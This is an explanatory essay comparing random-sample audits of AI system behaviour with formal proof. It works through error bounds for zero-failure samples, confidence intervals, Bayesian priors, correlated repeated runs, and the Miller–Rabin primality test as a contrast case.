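# What random sampling of an AI system's behaviour establishes, compared with proof

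## What is being compared when sampling is set against proof?

Sampling and proof are two ways of checking whether a computer system keeps to a rule. An engineer who uses sampling checks a selection of cases and estimates from them how often the system breaks the rule in general. To prove that the system keeps to the rule, an engineer starts from a precise description of the system and shows that it cannot break the rule in any case the description covers. Both methods are older than the language models that auditors now apply them to.

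A language model is a program that continues text. Given a prompt (instructions, a question, the conversation so far), it computes a probability for every possible next token, meaning a word or piece of a word, picks one, adds it to the text and repeats. A deployed model, meaning one that people outside the laboratory use, comes with standing instructions from the company that runs it and often with tools such as a customer database. Changing any of these can change the model's behaviour, so an audit has to name the configuration it covers. *Confidently Wrong, Silently So* (2026), an independent audit of a model that runs on users' own devices, covers only the version available to outside developers, and it urges auditors to test what people can deploy as well as what the vendor benchmarked.

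Customer service is one of the most common uses of AI systems. In *Screen Before You Serve*, Alcobaça, Rossell and colleagues (2026) describe such systems at the bank Nubank and list others at Airbnb and Amazon. Suppose a company's customer-service model must never reveal one customer's data to another. An auditor draws 1,000 conversations at random from all those the model held in one month, has each one checked, and finds no breaches.

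A breach could happen without a malicious user. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *What LLM Agents See and What Users Say*, tested shop agents (models that can act through tools) whose lookup tool searches by name and zip code and returns only the first match. They added a second customer with the same name and zip code and placed that customer first in the database. The agents leaked the second customer's data in about 92% of conversations and changed the wrong account in about a quarter.

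### Why one run of a prompt is not enough

A model's output can differ each time it is given the same prompt, so a single trial does not establish how the model handles that prompt. Much of this variation is deliberate, because the model picks each token at random, with more likely tokens picked more often. A setting called temperature controls how strongly the choice favours the more likely tokens. At temperature 0 the model always picks the most likely token, which ought to make the output repeatable.

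In practice, a model at temperature 0 often gives different answers to the same request. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) reports an experiment in which engineers asked one model to talk about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times at temperature 0 and got 80 different texts. All of them agreed for the first 102 tokens, then 992 placed Feynman's birth in "Queens, New York" and 8 in "New York City". The variation arises because computers round as they add, so the order of addition slightly alters the sum, and that order depends on how many users' requests the server is handling together. A tiny difference can change which of two closely matched tokens is chosen, after which the texts diverge. When the engineers made the order independent of the load, all 1,000 answers were identical. *LLM-42*, by Gond, Kamath and colleagues, traces the variation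 to the same source and notes that the simplest fix, to stop grouping requests as they arrive, slows the server severely.

Chance affects both which prompts arrive and how the model responds to each. *New Report*, published in February 2026 by the US standards agency NIST, separates the two statistically. A set of models averaged roughly 83% on two reasoning tasks, one about simple tables and one about logical validity, but they answered any given table question more consistently than any given validity question. An auditor who samples real conversations captures both kinds of chance, since each conversation records a prompt and the model's response to it.

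### Failures, populations and error bounds

A failure is an output or action that breaks a stated rule, as judged by a stated procedure. Both the rule and the procedure affect how many failures are counted. In *AgentPrivArena* (2026), a privacy test for AI agents, three models judge whether an output is a failure. Each model answers yes or no for every protected item, and a task counts as a leak if at least two of the three answer yes for at least one item. If all three had to answer yes, the count could fall without any change in the agent.

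A measured rate also depends on the unit counted. *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* (2026) defines one leak rate over sensitive items and another over whole runs. If ten runs each contain five sensitive items, and two of the runs leak one item each, the item rate is 2 in 50, or 4%, and the run rate is 2 in 10, or 20%. Both are correct, but a reader who mistakes one for the other will be off by a factor of five. In the customer-service audit, the unit is the conversation, which fails if it reveals any piece of another customer's data.

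The population is all the cases a claim is about, here every conversation in the month. The failure rate is the share of the population in which the system fails. A random sample is a set of cases drawn from the population by chance, with known probabilities of selection. In the simplest design, every conversation has the same chance of being selected. If the auditor picked conversations by hand, the sample might over-represent easy or hard cases, and nobody could calculate by how much. With a random sample, the probability of a misleading sample can be calculated from the sampling method and the number of failures in the population, whatever the conversations are about.

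A large audit at OpenAI shows how much work goes into defining the population to sample. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, drew user messages uniformly from recent ChatGPT traffic, kept each conversation up to that message, and had an unreleased model write the next reply. They fixed the grading instructions for each kind of failure before measuring, and later ran the same graders on real traffic to check their forecasts. The study covers about 1.3 million conversations. It excludes business accounts, temporary chats and conversations with attached files, among others, so its rates describe only the remaining traffic, and a claim about business customers would need a different sample.

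Many AI tests do not sample from real use. *CRMArena-Pro* (2025), a test of business agents, includes queries that ask for other customers' email addresses or order details. The share of these queries that succeed does not estimate how often an agent leaks data in an ordinary month, when customers may seldom ask for such information. A fixed test can also miss a fault. In the released version of the shop test that Zhao and colleagues modified, no two customers share a name and zip code, so no number of runs could reveal the lookup fault. NIST draws a related distinction between accuracy on the questions in a benchmark and accuracy across the wider population of similar questions. The second needs wider margins of error because the choice of questions adds random variation.

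A statistical audit samples a system's behaviour and reports a failure rate with an error bound, usually an interval with a confidence level. The confidence level is how often the procedure that produced the interval would capture the true value over repeated use. *The Claws in Plain Sight* (2026), a study of agents that disclose personal details through their tools, found leaks in 20 of 30 constructed sessions in which the agent had no visible privacy rule, a rate of 66.7%. With only 30 sessions, the 95% interval is wide, from 48.8% to 80.8%. Alcobaça and colleagues at Nubank used samples closer in size to the customer-service example. A model graded 1,000 real conversations from each of four versions of the bank's agent, pass or fail on five criteria, and the researchers reported the failure scores with 95% intervals.

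### What a proof is

A deductive proof is a chain of steps in which the conclusion must be true if the premises are. *Notes on Structured Programming* (Dijkstra, 1970) gives a small example. A program holds two numbers, *r* and *d*, with 0 ≤ *r* < *d*. It halves *d*, and then, if the new *d* is no larger than *r*, it subtracts *d* from *r*. Halving *d* leaves 0 ≤ *r* < 2*d*. If *d* ≤ *r*, the subtraction then gives 0 ≤ *r* < *d*. If *d* > *r*, the program does nothing more and the relation already holds. There are no other cases, so we can conclude without running the program that 0 ≤ *r* < *d* still holds afterwards for every pair of numbers that satisfies it at the start.

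Software can catch slips in long proofs. A machine-checked proof is a deductive proof that a person or AI system has written in a formal language and a program such as Lean has verified step by step. *Verified but Vacuous* (2026) lists several such tools, including Lean and Dafny, which check that code satisfies its specification, the precise statement of what the code must do.

Proof can establish much more than testing. In *SWE-Proof*, Ma, Mikek and colleagues (2026) took 500 real software problems, wrote a formal specification for each, and examined repairs by the model Claude Opus 4.8. About a quarter of the repairs that passed every hidden test still did the wrong thing on some input. A verified program is correct on every input its specification admits, including inputs no tester thought of. But the guarantee covers only what is in the specification, and no proof can show that a specification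 matches what people informally wanted. The software writer Hillel Wayne argues in *Testing can show the presence of bugs but not the absence* that although people commonly speak of proving a program correct, they actually prove "conformance to specification".

### Three kinds of claim

Three claims about a system need different evidence: that it can fail, that it fails no more often than a given rate, and that it never fails. Much confusion about audits comes from conflating them.

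If one of the 1,000 sampled conversations had contained another customer's address, we could deduce that the system can fail. This conclusion would need no confidence level, because it could not be false if the grader judged the conversation correctly. The conversation would not have to come from a random sample. A tester who looks for failures by hand can establish that a system can fail just as firmly, and may well do so sooner.

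The claim that the model fails at most so often is about a rate, so one conversation normally cannot confirm or refute it. A random sample with no failures supports the claim because a high failure rate would make such a sample very unlikely. If one conversation in ten were a failure, 1,000 random draws would almost certainly include some. If the auditor finds none, they can put the month's failure rate below about 0.3% at the 95% confidence level. This bound does not follow deductively from the sample, because even if all 1,000 judgements are right, the draw may have missed the bad conversations by chance. How often this kind of procedure gives a wrong bound can be proved mathematically, but that proof does not show that the bound is right in this case.

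The claim that the model never fails covers every case, but a sample with no failures leaves most cases unexamined. If the month held 100,000 conversations and exactly one was a failure, a random sample of 1,000 would have a 99% chance of missing it. Much larger samples can also miss rare failures. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that a failure that occurs once in ten million conversations would probably not appear in a simulation of a million. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), the company's plain-language account of the same work, gives a higher rate, about once in 200,000 messages, as the practical limit for detecting a behaviour.

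Establishing "never" requires a proof or a check of every case. The company could have graders read every conversation from one month, and the claim "no breach occurred that month" would then rest on a complete count. But the rule also covers next month, and there are far too many possible conversations to try. Dijkstra showed the same problem in a much simpler device, a circuit that multiplies two 27-bit numbers. There are 2<sup>54</sup> possible pairs, and at some tens of microseconds each, checking them all would take more than 10,000 years. A language model with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens can receive about 10<sup>47</sup> different prompts of only ten tokens. Wayne points out that testing and proof can also be combined. Someone might prove that if a program handles one input in a class correctly, it handles the whole class correctly. Testing one input from each class would then complete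 the argument. Such a proof requires knowledge of the program's structure, and Dijkstra thought the hope of establishing correctness lay in using that knowledge.

Dijkstra wrote that testing can be used to show the presence of bugs, "but never to show their ...". Karl Popper described the same asymmetry in science: one black swan refutes "all swans are white", but no number of white swans verifies it. Similarly, an auditor who finds one failure has established that the system can fail, whereas a sample with no failures lowers the plausible failure rate without establishing that the system never fails.

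Proof has the opposite asymmetry. *How Powerful are LLMs in Generating Formal Program Specifications?* (2026) explains that when an automated prover completes a proof, the result is guaranteed, but when it fails, the statement may be false or may be true but hard to prove. An engineer who tries and fails to prove that the customer-service model keeps data apart has therefore not shown that it leaks data.

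### What to ask of a clean audit

The auditor in the example has a random sample with no failures and a bound on the failure rate. Even if the true rate is below the bound, the auditor may not know that it is. The auditor has strong grounds for believing it, but they are statistical, like the grounds that someone with one ticket in a huge lottery has for expecting to lose. Many people would hesitate to say that the ticket holder knows, before the draw, that the ticket will lose.

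A competent reader can check a written proof line by line without trusting whoever wrote it, but a regulator who receives the audit has to trust that the auditor drew the conversations at random and did not discard an earlier, worse batch. If the auditor had found a breach, the transcript would be evidence of it, but there is no comparable evidence for a count of zero.

The result also doesn't explain why the model kept customers' data apart. The database tool may withhold other people's records, the model may follow its instructions reliably, or it may be that no two customers with the same name and zip code happened to write in that month. The count is the same in all three cases, but one new customer would be enough to cause a breach only in the last.

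## What does a random sample with a stated error bound entitle an auditor to say?

The auditor who read 1,000 randomly drawn conversations and found no breach put the month's failure rate below about 0.3%. That figure depends only on the random draw, the sample size and the chosen confidence level. It assumes that the graders judged every conversation correctly and that the month's conversations are the population the reader cares about.

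### The bound for a sample with no failures

If the true failure rate is *p*, a randomly drawn conversation is clean with probability 1 − *p*, and *n* independent draws are all clean with probability (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. If 0.1% of conversations contain a breach, a sample of 1,000 will be clean about 37% of the time, so a clean result is weak evidence against a rate that low. At 0.5%, the sample will be clean less than 1% of the time.

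To get a 95% bound, the auditor solves (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup> = 0.05 to find the rate *p* at which a sample of *n* conversations would have a 5% chance of being clean. Carter and Woolson (2004), in *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies*, derive the solution *p* = 1 − 0.05<sup>1/*n*</sup> for small medical trials. For 1,000 conversations, the bound is 0.299%. The natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, and that of 1 − *p* is about −*p* when *p* is small, so the bound is close to 3/*n*, which statisticians call the rule of three. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, urged surgeons to remember this rule whenever they read of an operation with no complications so far.

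An auditor would not normally draw the same conversation twice, so the draws are not quite independent, but the effect is negligible when sampling 1,000 conversations from a month of 100,000. If the sample contains no breaches, the month could still have had almost 300.

An auditor can also use the formula to plan the sample size. To put the rate below 1 in 10,000, the auditor needs about 30,000 clean conversations, and each further tenfold reduction takes ten times as many. Ruling out a high rate takes far fewer observations. Carter and Woolson give the example of cisplatin, a cancer drug that causes irreversible hearing loss in up to 31% of patients at one initial dose. If seven patients take it with a protective treatment and none loses any hearing, the investigators can put the rate below 31% at the 90% confidence level.

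If an auditor samples a million cases at random from a widely used AI system and finds no failures, the auditor can bound the failure rate at about 3 in a million. At that rate, a system used a billion times a day would fail about 3,000 times a day. Sampling enough cases to rule out that many failures is expensive, so auditors use other methods for very rare failures.

The 3,000 is an upper bound, and the true number could be zero. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems* (Winkler, Smith and Fryback, 2002) describes what can happen when someone uses the upper bound as an estimate. Smith's newborn daughter, Casey, was the first baby to test positive in a screening programme for rare metabolic disorders, after about 13,000 correct negatives. The rule of three puts the test's false-positive rate at no more than 3 in 13,000. If the rate were that high, and the disorder affected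 one baby in 250,000, the chance that Casey was ill would be about 2%. With the paper's best estimate of the false-positive rate, 1 in 14,000, the chance is about 5%, so the seemingly cautious figure made a dangerous illness look less likely than it was.

### When the sample contains failures

Suppose the auditor reads 10,000 conversations and finds 5 breaches, an observed rate of 0.05%. The auditor can put lower and upper limits on the breach rate with the Clopper–Pearson interval, often called exact because it uses the true probabilities of each count. The lower limit is the rate at which 5 or more breaches would have a 2.5% chance, and the upper limit is the rate at which 5 or fewer would have a 2.5% chance. Here the limits are 0.016% and 0.117%, or about 160 to 1,170 breaches in a month of a million conversations.

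For a clean sample, the same two-sided method gives an upper limit of about 3.7/*n*, because it allows only a 2.5% chance of error on that side. An auditor should therefore decide before looking at the results whether to report one limit or two.

Textbooks usually teach a simpler interval: the observed rate, plus or minus 1.96 times √(*r*(1 − *r*)/*n*), where *r* is the observed rate. It uses the normal approximation, which assumes that the count of failures follows a symmetrical bell curve. Counts of rare events are lopsided, since they can't fall below zero but can run well above their average. For 5 failures in 10,000, the formula gives 0.006% to 0.094%, which is too low at both ends. With one, two or three failures, its lower limit is negative. With none, the interval shrinks to a single point at zero, as though the auditor had proved that the system never fails. Bowyer, Aitchison and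 Ivanova (2025) point this out in *Position*, which argues against using the formula for small AI tests.

A larger sample does not reliably fix this. Brown, Cai and DasGupta (2001), in *Interval Estimation for a Binomial Proportion*, calculated how often the textbook 95% interval contains a true rate of 0.5%. It does so 94.5% of the time with 591 cases, but only 79.2% of the time with 592. The drop comes from samples with exactly one failure, which occur about 15% of the time. Their upper limit is just above 0.5% with 591 cases and just below it with 592.

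Statisticians disagree about the best replacement. Bowyer and colleagues prefer Edwin Wilson's interval, because Clopper–Pearson intervals tend to be wider than necessary. But Brown and colleagues note that Wilson's interval contains the true rate much less often than it should at some rates very close to zero, where auditors hope a system's failure rate lies. The Clopper–Pearson interval always contains the true rate at least as often as its stated confidence level requires, which seems worth some extra width when failures are rare. For 5 failures in 10,000 the choice hardly matters, since Wilson's interval runs from 0.021% to 0.117%.

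### What 95% confidence means

A procedure's confidence level can differ from how much trust one result deserves. Morey, Hoekstra and colleagues (2015), in *The fallacy of placing confidence in confidence intervals*, show this with a deliberately silly procedure. A statistician takes two measurements to estimate an average. If the first is larger, the statistician reports an interval that contains every number, and otherwise an interval that contains none. The interval contains the true average half the time, so the procedure has a 50% confidence level. Yet anyone who sees the reported interval knows for certain whether it contains the true average.

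Clopper–Pearson intervals are far more sensible, but the same logic applies to them. The auditor cannot infer from the 95% level alone that there is a 95% probability that this month's rate is below 0.3%. Jerzy Neyman, who devised confidence intervals in the 1930s, asked whether one could make that inference about a particular interval and replied that the answer was "obviously in the negative". In *Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals*, Lytsy, Johansson and colleagues (2026) reviewed 55 studies with more than 15,000 participants and found that this misreading was common even among people with substantial statistical training.

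Suppose 1,000 companies submit systems for audit, and every system has a true failure rate of 0.4%. An auditor samples 1,000 conversations from each. About 18 of the samples will contain no failures by luck, and those companies will receive certificates stating a failure rate below 0.3% at 95% confidence. The procedure is working as specified, since it gives a wrong bound in under 5% of audits, but every certificate based on a clean sample is wrong. If every system had a true failure rate below 0.3%, all of those certificates would be right. How far to trust a clean result therefore depends partly on the failure rates of the systems submitted, which the confidence level doesn't measure.

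*The Bayesian lens and Bayesian blinkers* takes the harsher view that once a confidence interval contains actual numbers, its meaning is impossible to describe. An auditor with a clean sample can at least describe the result plainly: "I drew 1,000 of the month's conversations at random and found no breaches. If more than 0.3% of the month's conversations had been breaches, a sample like mine would have had less than a 5% chance of being clean." If the grading was right, this statement is true whatever the actual breach rate. Neyman thought that users of his confidence intervals should then act as if the rate were within the limits, because people who always do so will seldom be wrong in the long run. He considered this a decision about how to behave, not a conclusion about the rate.

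### A probability for the rate itself

When Neyman presented the theory, the statistician Arthur Bowley worried that the confidence might be a "confidence trick", as Morey and colleagues quote him. After a clean sample, either the failure rate is low or something improbable has happened, and Bowley held that we can weigh these possibilities only if we first judge how likely the various rates were. In Bayesian statistics, the auditor states that judgement as a prior, a probability distribution over the possible failure rates before seeing the sample, and then updates it using Bayes' theorem. The auditor can then make the kind of statement most readers want, such as "there is a 95% probability that the rate is below 0.3%".

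With a uniform prior, which treats every rate from 0 to 100% as equally likely, a clean sample of *n* cases gives a 95% limit of about 3/(*n* + 1). For 1,000 conversations this almost exactly matches the rule of three, which may be one reason people confuse the two kinds of statement. But the match depends on the prior. The Jeffreys prior, another standard choice meant to represent having little information, puts more weight on rates near 0 and 100% and gives a limit of about 0.19% for the same 1,000 conversations.

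Neither is realistic for a deployed model. A uniform prior gives even odds that the model leaks data in more than half of its conversations, and nobody at the company believes that. Winkler and colleagues recommend using what one already knows. Their example is a new contrast agent, a substance that makes tissue visible on X-rays. None of the first 167 patients had a serious reaction, so the rule of three gives an upper limit of 1.8%. The old agent, however, caused reactions in only 0.15% of patients. With a prior that averages 0.15% and puts 95% of its weight below 0.75%, the limit for the same 167 patients is 0.11%, about a sixteenth of the first figure.

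An auditor with good records of earlier versions of a model could build such a prior. A regulator might reject it, particularly if the company had supplied the records or if the new version worked differently. When no failures have occurred, there is too little data to bring the two into agreement. If the audit reports the number of failures and the sample size along with its interval, each can at least do the calculation with their own prior.

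### What the random draw contributes

If a random number generator picks the 1,000 conversations after the month has ended, neither the auditor nor a company that wants a clean result can influence which ones the graders read. The company also cannot tidy them up in advance, because it doesn't know which will be picked.

The draw also supplies the probabilities behind the error bound. Suppose 300 of the month's 100,000 conversations were breaches. A random sample of 1,000 has about a 5% chance of missing them all, whether they were scattered through the month or all happened on one Saturday night, so the auditor needs no theory of when or why breaches occur. If the auditor had instead read the first 1,000 conversations of the month, the chance of missing every breach would depend entirely on when they happened, and the auditor would have to guess that to state an error bound. Statisticians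 call reasoning that relies on the draw alone design-based inference. Lytsy and colleagues give the example of Ronald Fisher's randomisation test, in which the random assignment of treatments in an experiment is enough to justify a conclusion about the people who took part.

Many Bayesians object that the method of drawing a sample should not matter once the auditor has seen the sample. Bayes' theorem compares how probable the data are under each possible failure rate. The random number generator was just as likely to pick these 1,000 conversations whether or not they contained breaches. Its chance of picking them therefore multiplies all those probabilities by the same number and cancels out, leaving only the transcripts as evidence. Suppose also that all 1,000 conversations happen to come from Monday mornings. The stated bound is still 0.3%, because it averages over all the samples the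 generator might have picked, but an auditor who can see the dates has good reason to distrust it.

Defenders of randomisation can answer that the cancellation depends on the random draw. If an auditor tends to skip long, angry conversations, and breaches are more common in those, the chance of selection is correlated with breaches and no longer cancels. A Bayesian would then have to model the auditor's habits. A random draw makes that unnecessary and gives the Bayesian a reason to treat the 99,000 unread conversations as similar to the 1,000 that the graders read. So both schools have reason to insist on random selection before the data arrive.

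The Monday-morning sample is a harder objection to answer. An auditor can prevent that accident by dividing the month into days and drawing at random within each day, but no design can balance every feature that might matter. The objection is right that the bound does not account for visible defects in the sample, and an auditor who notices one should report it and adjust the estimate.

### Why repeated runs add less than they seem to

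The error bound assumes that the sampled cases are independent. Many AI tests break this assumption by running each prompt several times and counting every run as a separate case. If a model mishandles a prompt once, it will often mishandle it again, so the tenth run on a prompt usually adds less information than the first run on a new one.

The standard correction for repeated runs on the same prompt comes from the survey statistician Leslie Kish. *GYROval* (2026), a test of the cultural values that models express, applies it to AI evaluation. If each prompt has *R* runs and the correlation between runs on the same prompt is ρ, the variance of the estimated rate is 1 + (*R* − 1)ρ times what it would be with the same number of independent cases. A correlation of 0 means that two runs on one prompt are no more alike than runs on different prompts, and a correlation of 1 means that they always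 agree. With 1,000 prompts, 10 runs each and a correlation of 0.5, the factor is 1 + 9 × 0.5 = 5.5, so the 10,000 runs give about as much precision as 10,000/5.5, or roughly 1,800, independent cases. More runs on the same 1,000 prompts could never raise that number above 2,000.

Real correlations can be higher. Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, had 16 models attempt 99 programming problems, five times each under each of two prompts. On average, a model passed all five attempts or failed all five on about 80% of the problems. The median correlation between attempts at the same problem was 0.744. At that level, a model's 495 attempts under one prompt give about as much information as 125 independent cases. An interval that treated the attempts as independent was about half as wide as it should have been for predicting performance on new problems. With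 corrected intervals, 12 of the 15 pairs of adjacent models in the ranking were too close to distinguish.

Questions that share material cause the same problem. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, examined a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages. Allowing for the shared passages tripled the standard error, a measure of how far the score would typically vary from one sample to another.

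Researchers can avoid the problem by treating the prompt or task as the unit. *Evaluating Local Language Model Agents for Data Engineering* (2026) did this with 15 tasks and five attempts at each. It drew 15 tasks at random from the 15, allowing repeats, kept all five attempts at each task drawn, and recalculated the pass rate. It repeated this 10,000 times and took its interval from the spread of the results. Such intervals are typically about 1.5 times as wide as those based on separate attempts. *Prominence-Stratified Failure Modes in Retrieval-Augmented Commercial Recommendation* (2026), a 37,000-run audit of the brands that models recommend, uses the same method when comparing sets of 750 runs on 50 prompts.

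If none of the 10,000 runs fails, the auditor has no data on whether failures cluster on particular prompts, and so cannot estimate the correlation. The safe course is to take *n* as the 1,000 prompts, so that 3/*n* gives a bound of 0.3%, even though using all 10,000 runs would give 0.03%.

The auditor of the customer-service model doesn't have this problem, even if some customers wrote many times that month. *GYROval* cites work by Alberto Abadie and colleagues showing that the need for a correction depends on how the researcher drew the sample, and that similarity within groups doesn't by itself make one necessary. An auditor who draws conversations one by one from the whole month can use the ordinary bound. If the auditor instead drew 100 customers and read all their conversations, several conversations with the same customer would give less information than the same number drawn one by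 one.

### A fixed set of questions or a wider population

The value of repeated runs also depends on the population. Zhou and colleagues found that the interval that was too narrow for new problems was about twice as wide as necessary for the 99 problems themselves. If a claim concerns only those problems, differences in difficulty between them are not sampling error, because the list will not change. The only uncertainty left comes from how the model's responses vary between runs, and more runs reduce that uncertainty.

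*Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), published by NIST in February 2026 as AI 800-3, calls accuracy on the fixed set "benchmark accuracy" and accuracy on the wider population "generalized accuracy". The estimated scores for the two were similar when NIST evaluated 22 leading models on three benchmarks, but NIST notes that two models can differ significantly on a benchmark without differing significantly on the wider population. A company can therefore know which model did better on a particular exam without knowing which would do better on similar future work.

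The usual calculation takes the average score and estimates its error by dividing the spread of the question scores by the square root of the number of questions. Keller and colleagues show that this gives valid intervals for generalized accuracy but needlessly wide ones for benchmark accuracy. They also demonstrate a statistical model that estimates each question's difficulty together with each AI system's ability. This model gives narrower intervals for generalized accuracy but requires more assumptions about how difficulty varies.

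NIST has also drafted voluntary guidance on running such tests, AI 800-2, and its *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* invited comments on the draft until the end of March 2026. According to Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), the draft recognises two sources of variation that add together, the randomness of a model's outputs and the hypothetical sampling of test questions. The Princeton researchers wanted repeated runs to be a basic requirement because they show whether an agent fails the same tasks each time, not because they narrow the intervals. Two agents may both succeed 70% of the time, but engineers can find and fix the failures if one always fails the same tasks, and have no such target if the other fails different tasks on each run.

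Miller's method treats a benchmark's questions as a random sample from a hypothetical, infinite population of unseen questions, but usually somebody wrote or collected them. An interval for generalized accuracy therefore depends on the assumption that the questions resemble a random sample. Zhou and colleagues, for example, used the most recent problems on a website, and they call generalising beyond those problems an idealisation. The customer-service auditor needs no such assumption for the month in question, because all the conversations were on file and a random number generator chose among them. To apply the 0.3% bound to next month, the auditor would have to assume that next month's conversations will resemble this month's.

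## Why can a randomised check settle a mathematical question but not show that an AI system never fails?

Cryptographers use random sampling to test whether a very large number is prime, meaning divisible only by 1 and itself. Ten random draws can leave little doubt about a number with more than 300 digits. In the customer-service audit, 1,000 draws found no breach, but there could still have been almost 300 among the month's 100,000 conversations. The difference comes from a theorem about composite numbers (whole numbers above 1 that are not prime), and there is no comparable theorem for AI models.

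Some encryption systems need large primes. Quanta Magazine's *How to Build a Big Prime Number* (2023) explains that the simplest way to find one is to pick a random number of the right length, check whether it is prime, and try another if it isn't. Searching for divisors of a number this large would take far longer than the age of the universe, so cryptographers use a check that doesn't look for divisors.

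### The Miller–Rabin test

The computer scientist Gary Miller devised the method in 1976, and Michael Rabin turned it into a randomised test in 1980. It works with remainders. In a test of 65, for example, the number 256 counts as 61, because 256 leaves a remainder of 61 on division by 65. To test an odd number *n*:

1. Write *n* − 1 as 2<sup>*s*</sup> × *d*, where *d* is odd.
2. Pick a number *b*, called the base, at random from 1 to *n* − 1.
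3. Calculate *b*<sup>*d*</sup>, then keep squaring until the list has *s* numbers, replacing each with its remainder on division by *n*.
4. If the list starts with 1 or contains *n* − 1, then *n* passes this round. Otherwise *n* is certainly composite, and *b* is a "witness" to that.

For 65, the list has six numbers and starts with the base itself, because 64 is 2<sup>6</sup> × 1. Base 2 gives 2, 4, 16, 61, 16, 61. This list neither starts with 1 nor contains 64, so 65 is composite. The calculation shows this without finding the factors, 5 and 13. Base 8 gives 8 and then 64, so 65 passes that round even though it is composite. Of the 64 possible bases, 65 passes with six (1, 8, 18, 47, 57 and 64), and the other 58 are witnesses. A test with one random base would miss that 65 is composite about 9% of the time, and a test with three independent random bases would miss it about 0.08% of the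 time.

A prime passes with every base. If *n* is prime, *b*<sup>*n*−1</sup> always leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by *n* (Fermat's little theorem). The last number in the list squares to *b*<sup>*n*−1</sup>, so its square counts as 1. If *x*<sup>2</sup> counts as 1, then *n* divides (*x* − 1)(*x* + 1). A prime that divides a product must divide one of its factors, so *x* must be 1 or *n* − 1. The last number is therefore 1 or *n* − 1. If it is *n* − 1, the prime passes. If it is 1, the same argument applies to the number before it, and so on back through the list. Either *n* − 1 appears somewhere or the list starts with 1, and the prime passes in both cases. With the prime 17 and base 3, the list is 3, 9, 13, 16, which ends in *n* − 1.

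Rabin proved that for every odd composite number, at least 3/4 of the bases are witnesses. For 9, the proportion is exactly 3/4, since six of its eight bases are witnesses. An odd composite number therefore passes *k* rounds, each with an independent random base, with probability at most 1/4<sup>*k*</sup>. For ten rounds, that is less than one in a million. This bound doesn't depend on the size of the number, so ten random bases give the same guarantee for a number with 10<sup>308</sup> possible bases as for one with a thousand.

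### How likely is a number that passes to be composite?

Philosophers call a passed test of this kind a probabilistic proof. Hamami's *Probabilistic Proofs, Lottery Propositions, and Mathematical Knowledge* gives 1/4<sup>*k*</sup> as an upper limit on the probability that the test is wrong when it declares a number prime. Rabin's theorem instead limits the probability that a composite number passes. To get from one to the other, we also need to know how common primes were among the numbers tested. Leaving that out is the same mistake as reading a 95% confidence level as a 95% probability that a particular bound is right.

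Near a large number *n*, about one number in ln *n* is prime, where ln is the natural logarithm. For 1,024-bit numbers, which have about 308 digits, ln *n* is roughly 710. Half of those numbers are even, so about one odd number in 355 is prime. Before any testing, the odds against a random odd candidate being prime are therefore about 354 to 1.

Suppose a computer tests 355 million such candidates with ten rounds each. About a million are prime, and all of those pass. Of the 354 million composites, we should expect at most about 338 to pass. The odds that a passing candidate is composite are therefore at most 338 to a million, or about 3.4 in 10,000. Those odds are small, but they are about 350 times 1/4<sup>10</sup>.

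Easwaran (2009), in *Probabilistic Proofs and Transferability*, gives the general rule: after a number passes *k* rounds, the probability that it is composite is at most 1/4<sup>*k*</sup> times the prior odds against its being prime. Each round divides this limit by four, so even very unfavourable odds require few extra rounds. Five more rounds offset odds of 354 to 1, and ten more offset odds of a million to 1. After 20 rounds, the odds that our random candidate is composite are at most about 3 in 10 billion.

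The actual risk for a random candidate is lower still, because nearly every base is a witness for most large composites. That lower risk can't be assumed if a stranger supplies the number, since the stranger might have looked for a composite with unusually few witnesses. Rabin's limit still holds as long as the stranger cannot predict the bases. Mathematicians have constructed composites that pass with every base on a fixed list. Drawing the bases at random protects the tester from such numbers, just as drawing conversations at random protects an auditor from a company that would clean up the ones it expected to be checked.

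For a randomly generated candidate, the prior odds reflect how often such numbers are prime. For a particular number, the odds can only describe a degree of belief, because the number either is prime or isn't. Easwaran notes that standard Bayesian theory has difficulty accommodating such degrees of belief, because it requires anyone who is certain of the axioms of arithmetic to be equally certain of everything that follows from them, including which numbers are prime. Philosophers have proposed ways to relax this requirement, but Easwaran considers none of them fully satisfactory. It is a separate question whether someone who has only run the test knows that the number is prime.

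### What the randomness is for

In 2002 Manindra Agrawal, Neeraj Kayal and Nitin Saxena published a test for whether a number is prime that makes no random choices and always gives the right answer. It runs in polynomial time, meaning that its number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the number of digits. But it is much slower than Miller–Rabin on numbers of the size cryptographers use.

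Miller's 1976 version was deterministic too, but it depended on the unproved generalised Riemann hypothesis. The ordinary Riemann hypothesis is about the zeta function, which governs how often primes occur, and the generalised hypothesis extends it to a family of functions called Dirichlet L-functions. Eric Bach showed that, if the generalised hypothesis is true, every odd composite *n* has a witness no larger than 2(ln *n*)<sup>2</sup>, so trying every base up to that limit shows whether *n* is prime. For a 1,024-bit number, this means trying about a million bases. Rabin's use of random bases removed the need for the hypothesis but introduced a small chance of error.

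In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, proved the Riemann hypothesis with the AI model Claude. Miller's test needs more than the ordinary hypothesis, but the machine-checked proof also covers the generalised hypothesis for Dirichlet L-functions, according to unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026) and International Business Times Australia's *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). It does not cover all wider families of L-functions. The joint statement from the Lean and Mathlib organisations, quoted in Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), certifies only the ordinary hypothesis. For the generalised form, unwire.hk cites a separate check by Andrew Sutherland at MIT, who found that the main theorems use only Lean's three standard axioms.

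Miller's deterministic test therefore no longer depends on an unproved assumption. Rabin's version is still far quicker, since testing ten bases takes about a hundred-thousandth of the work of testing a million. Randomness makes the primality test fast, but passing it with ten random bases would be weak evidence that a number is prime without Rabin's theorem about how many witnesses a composite must have.

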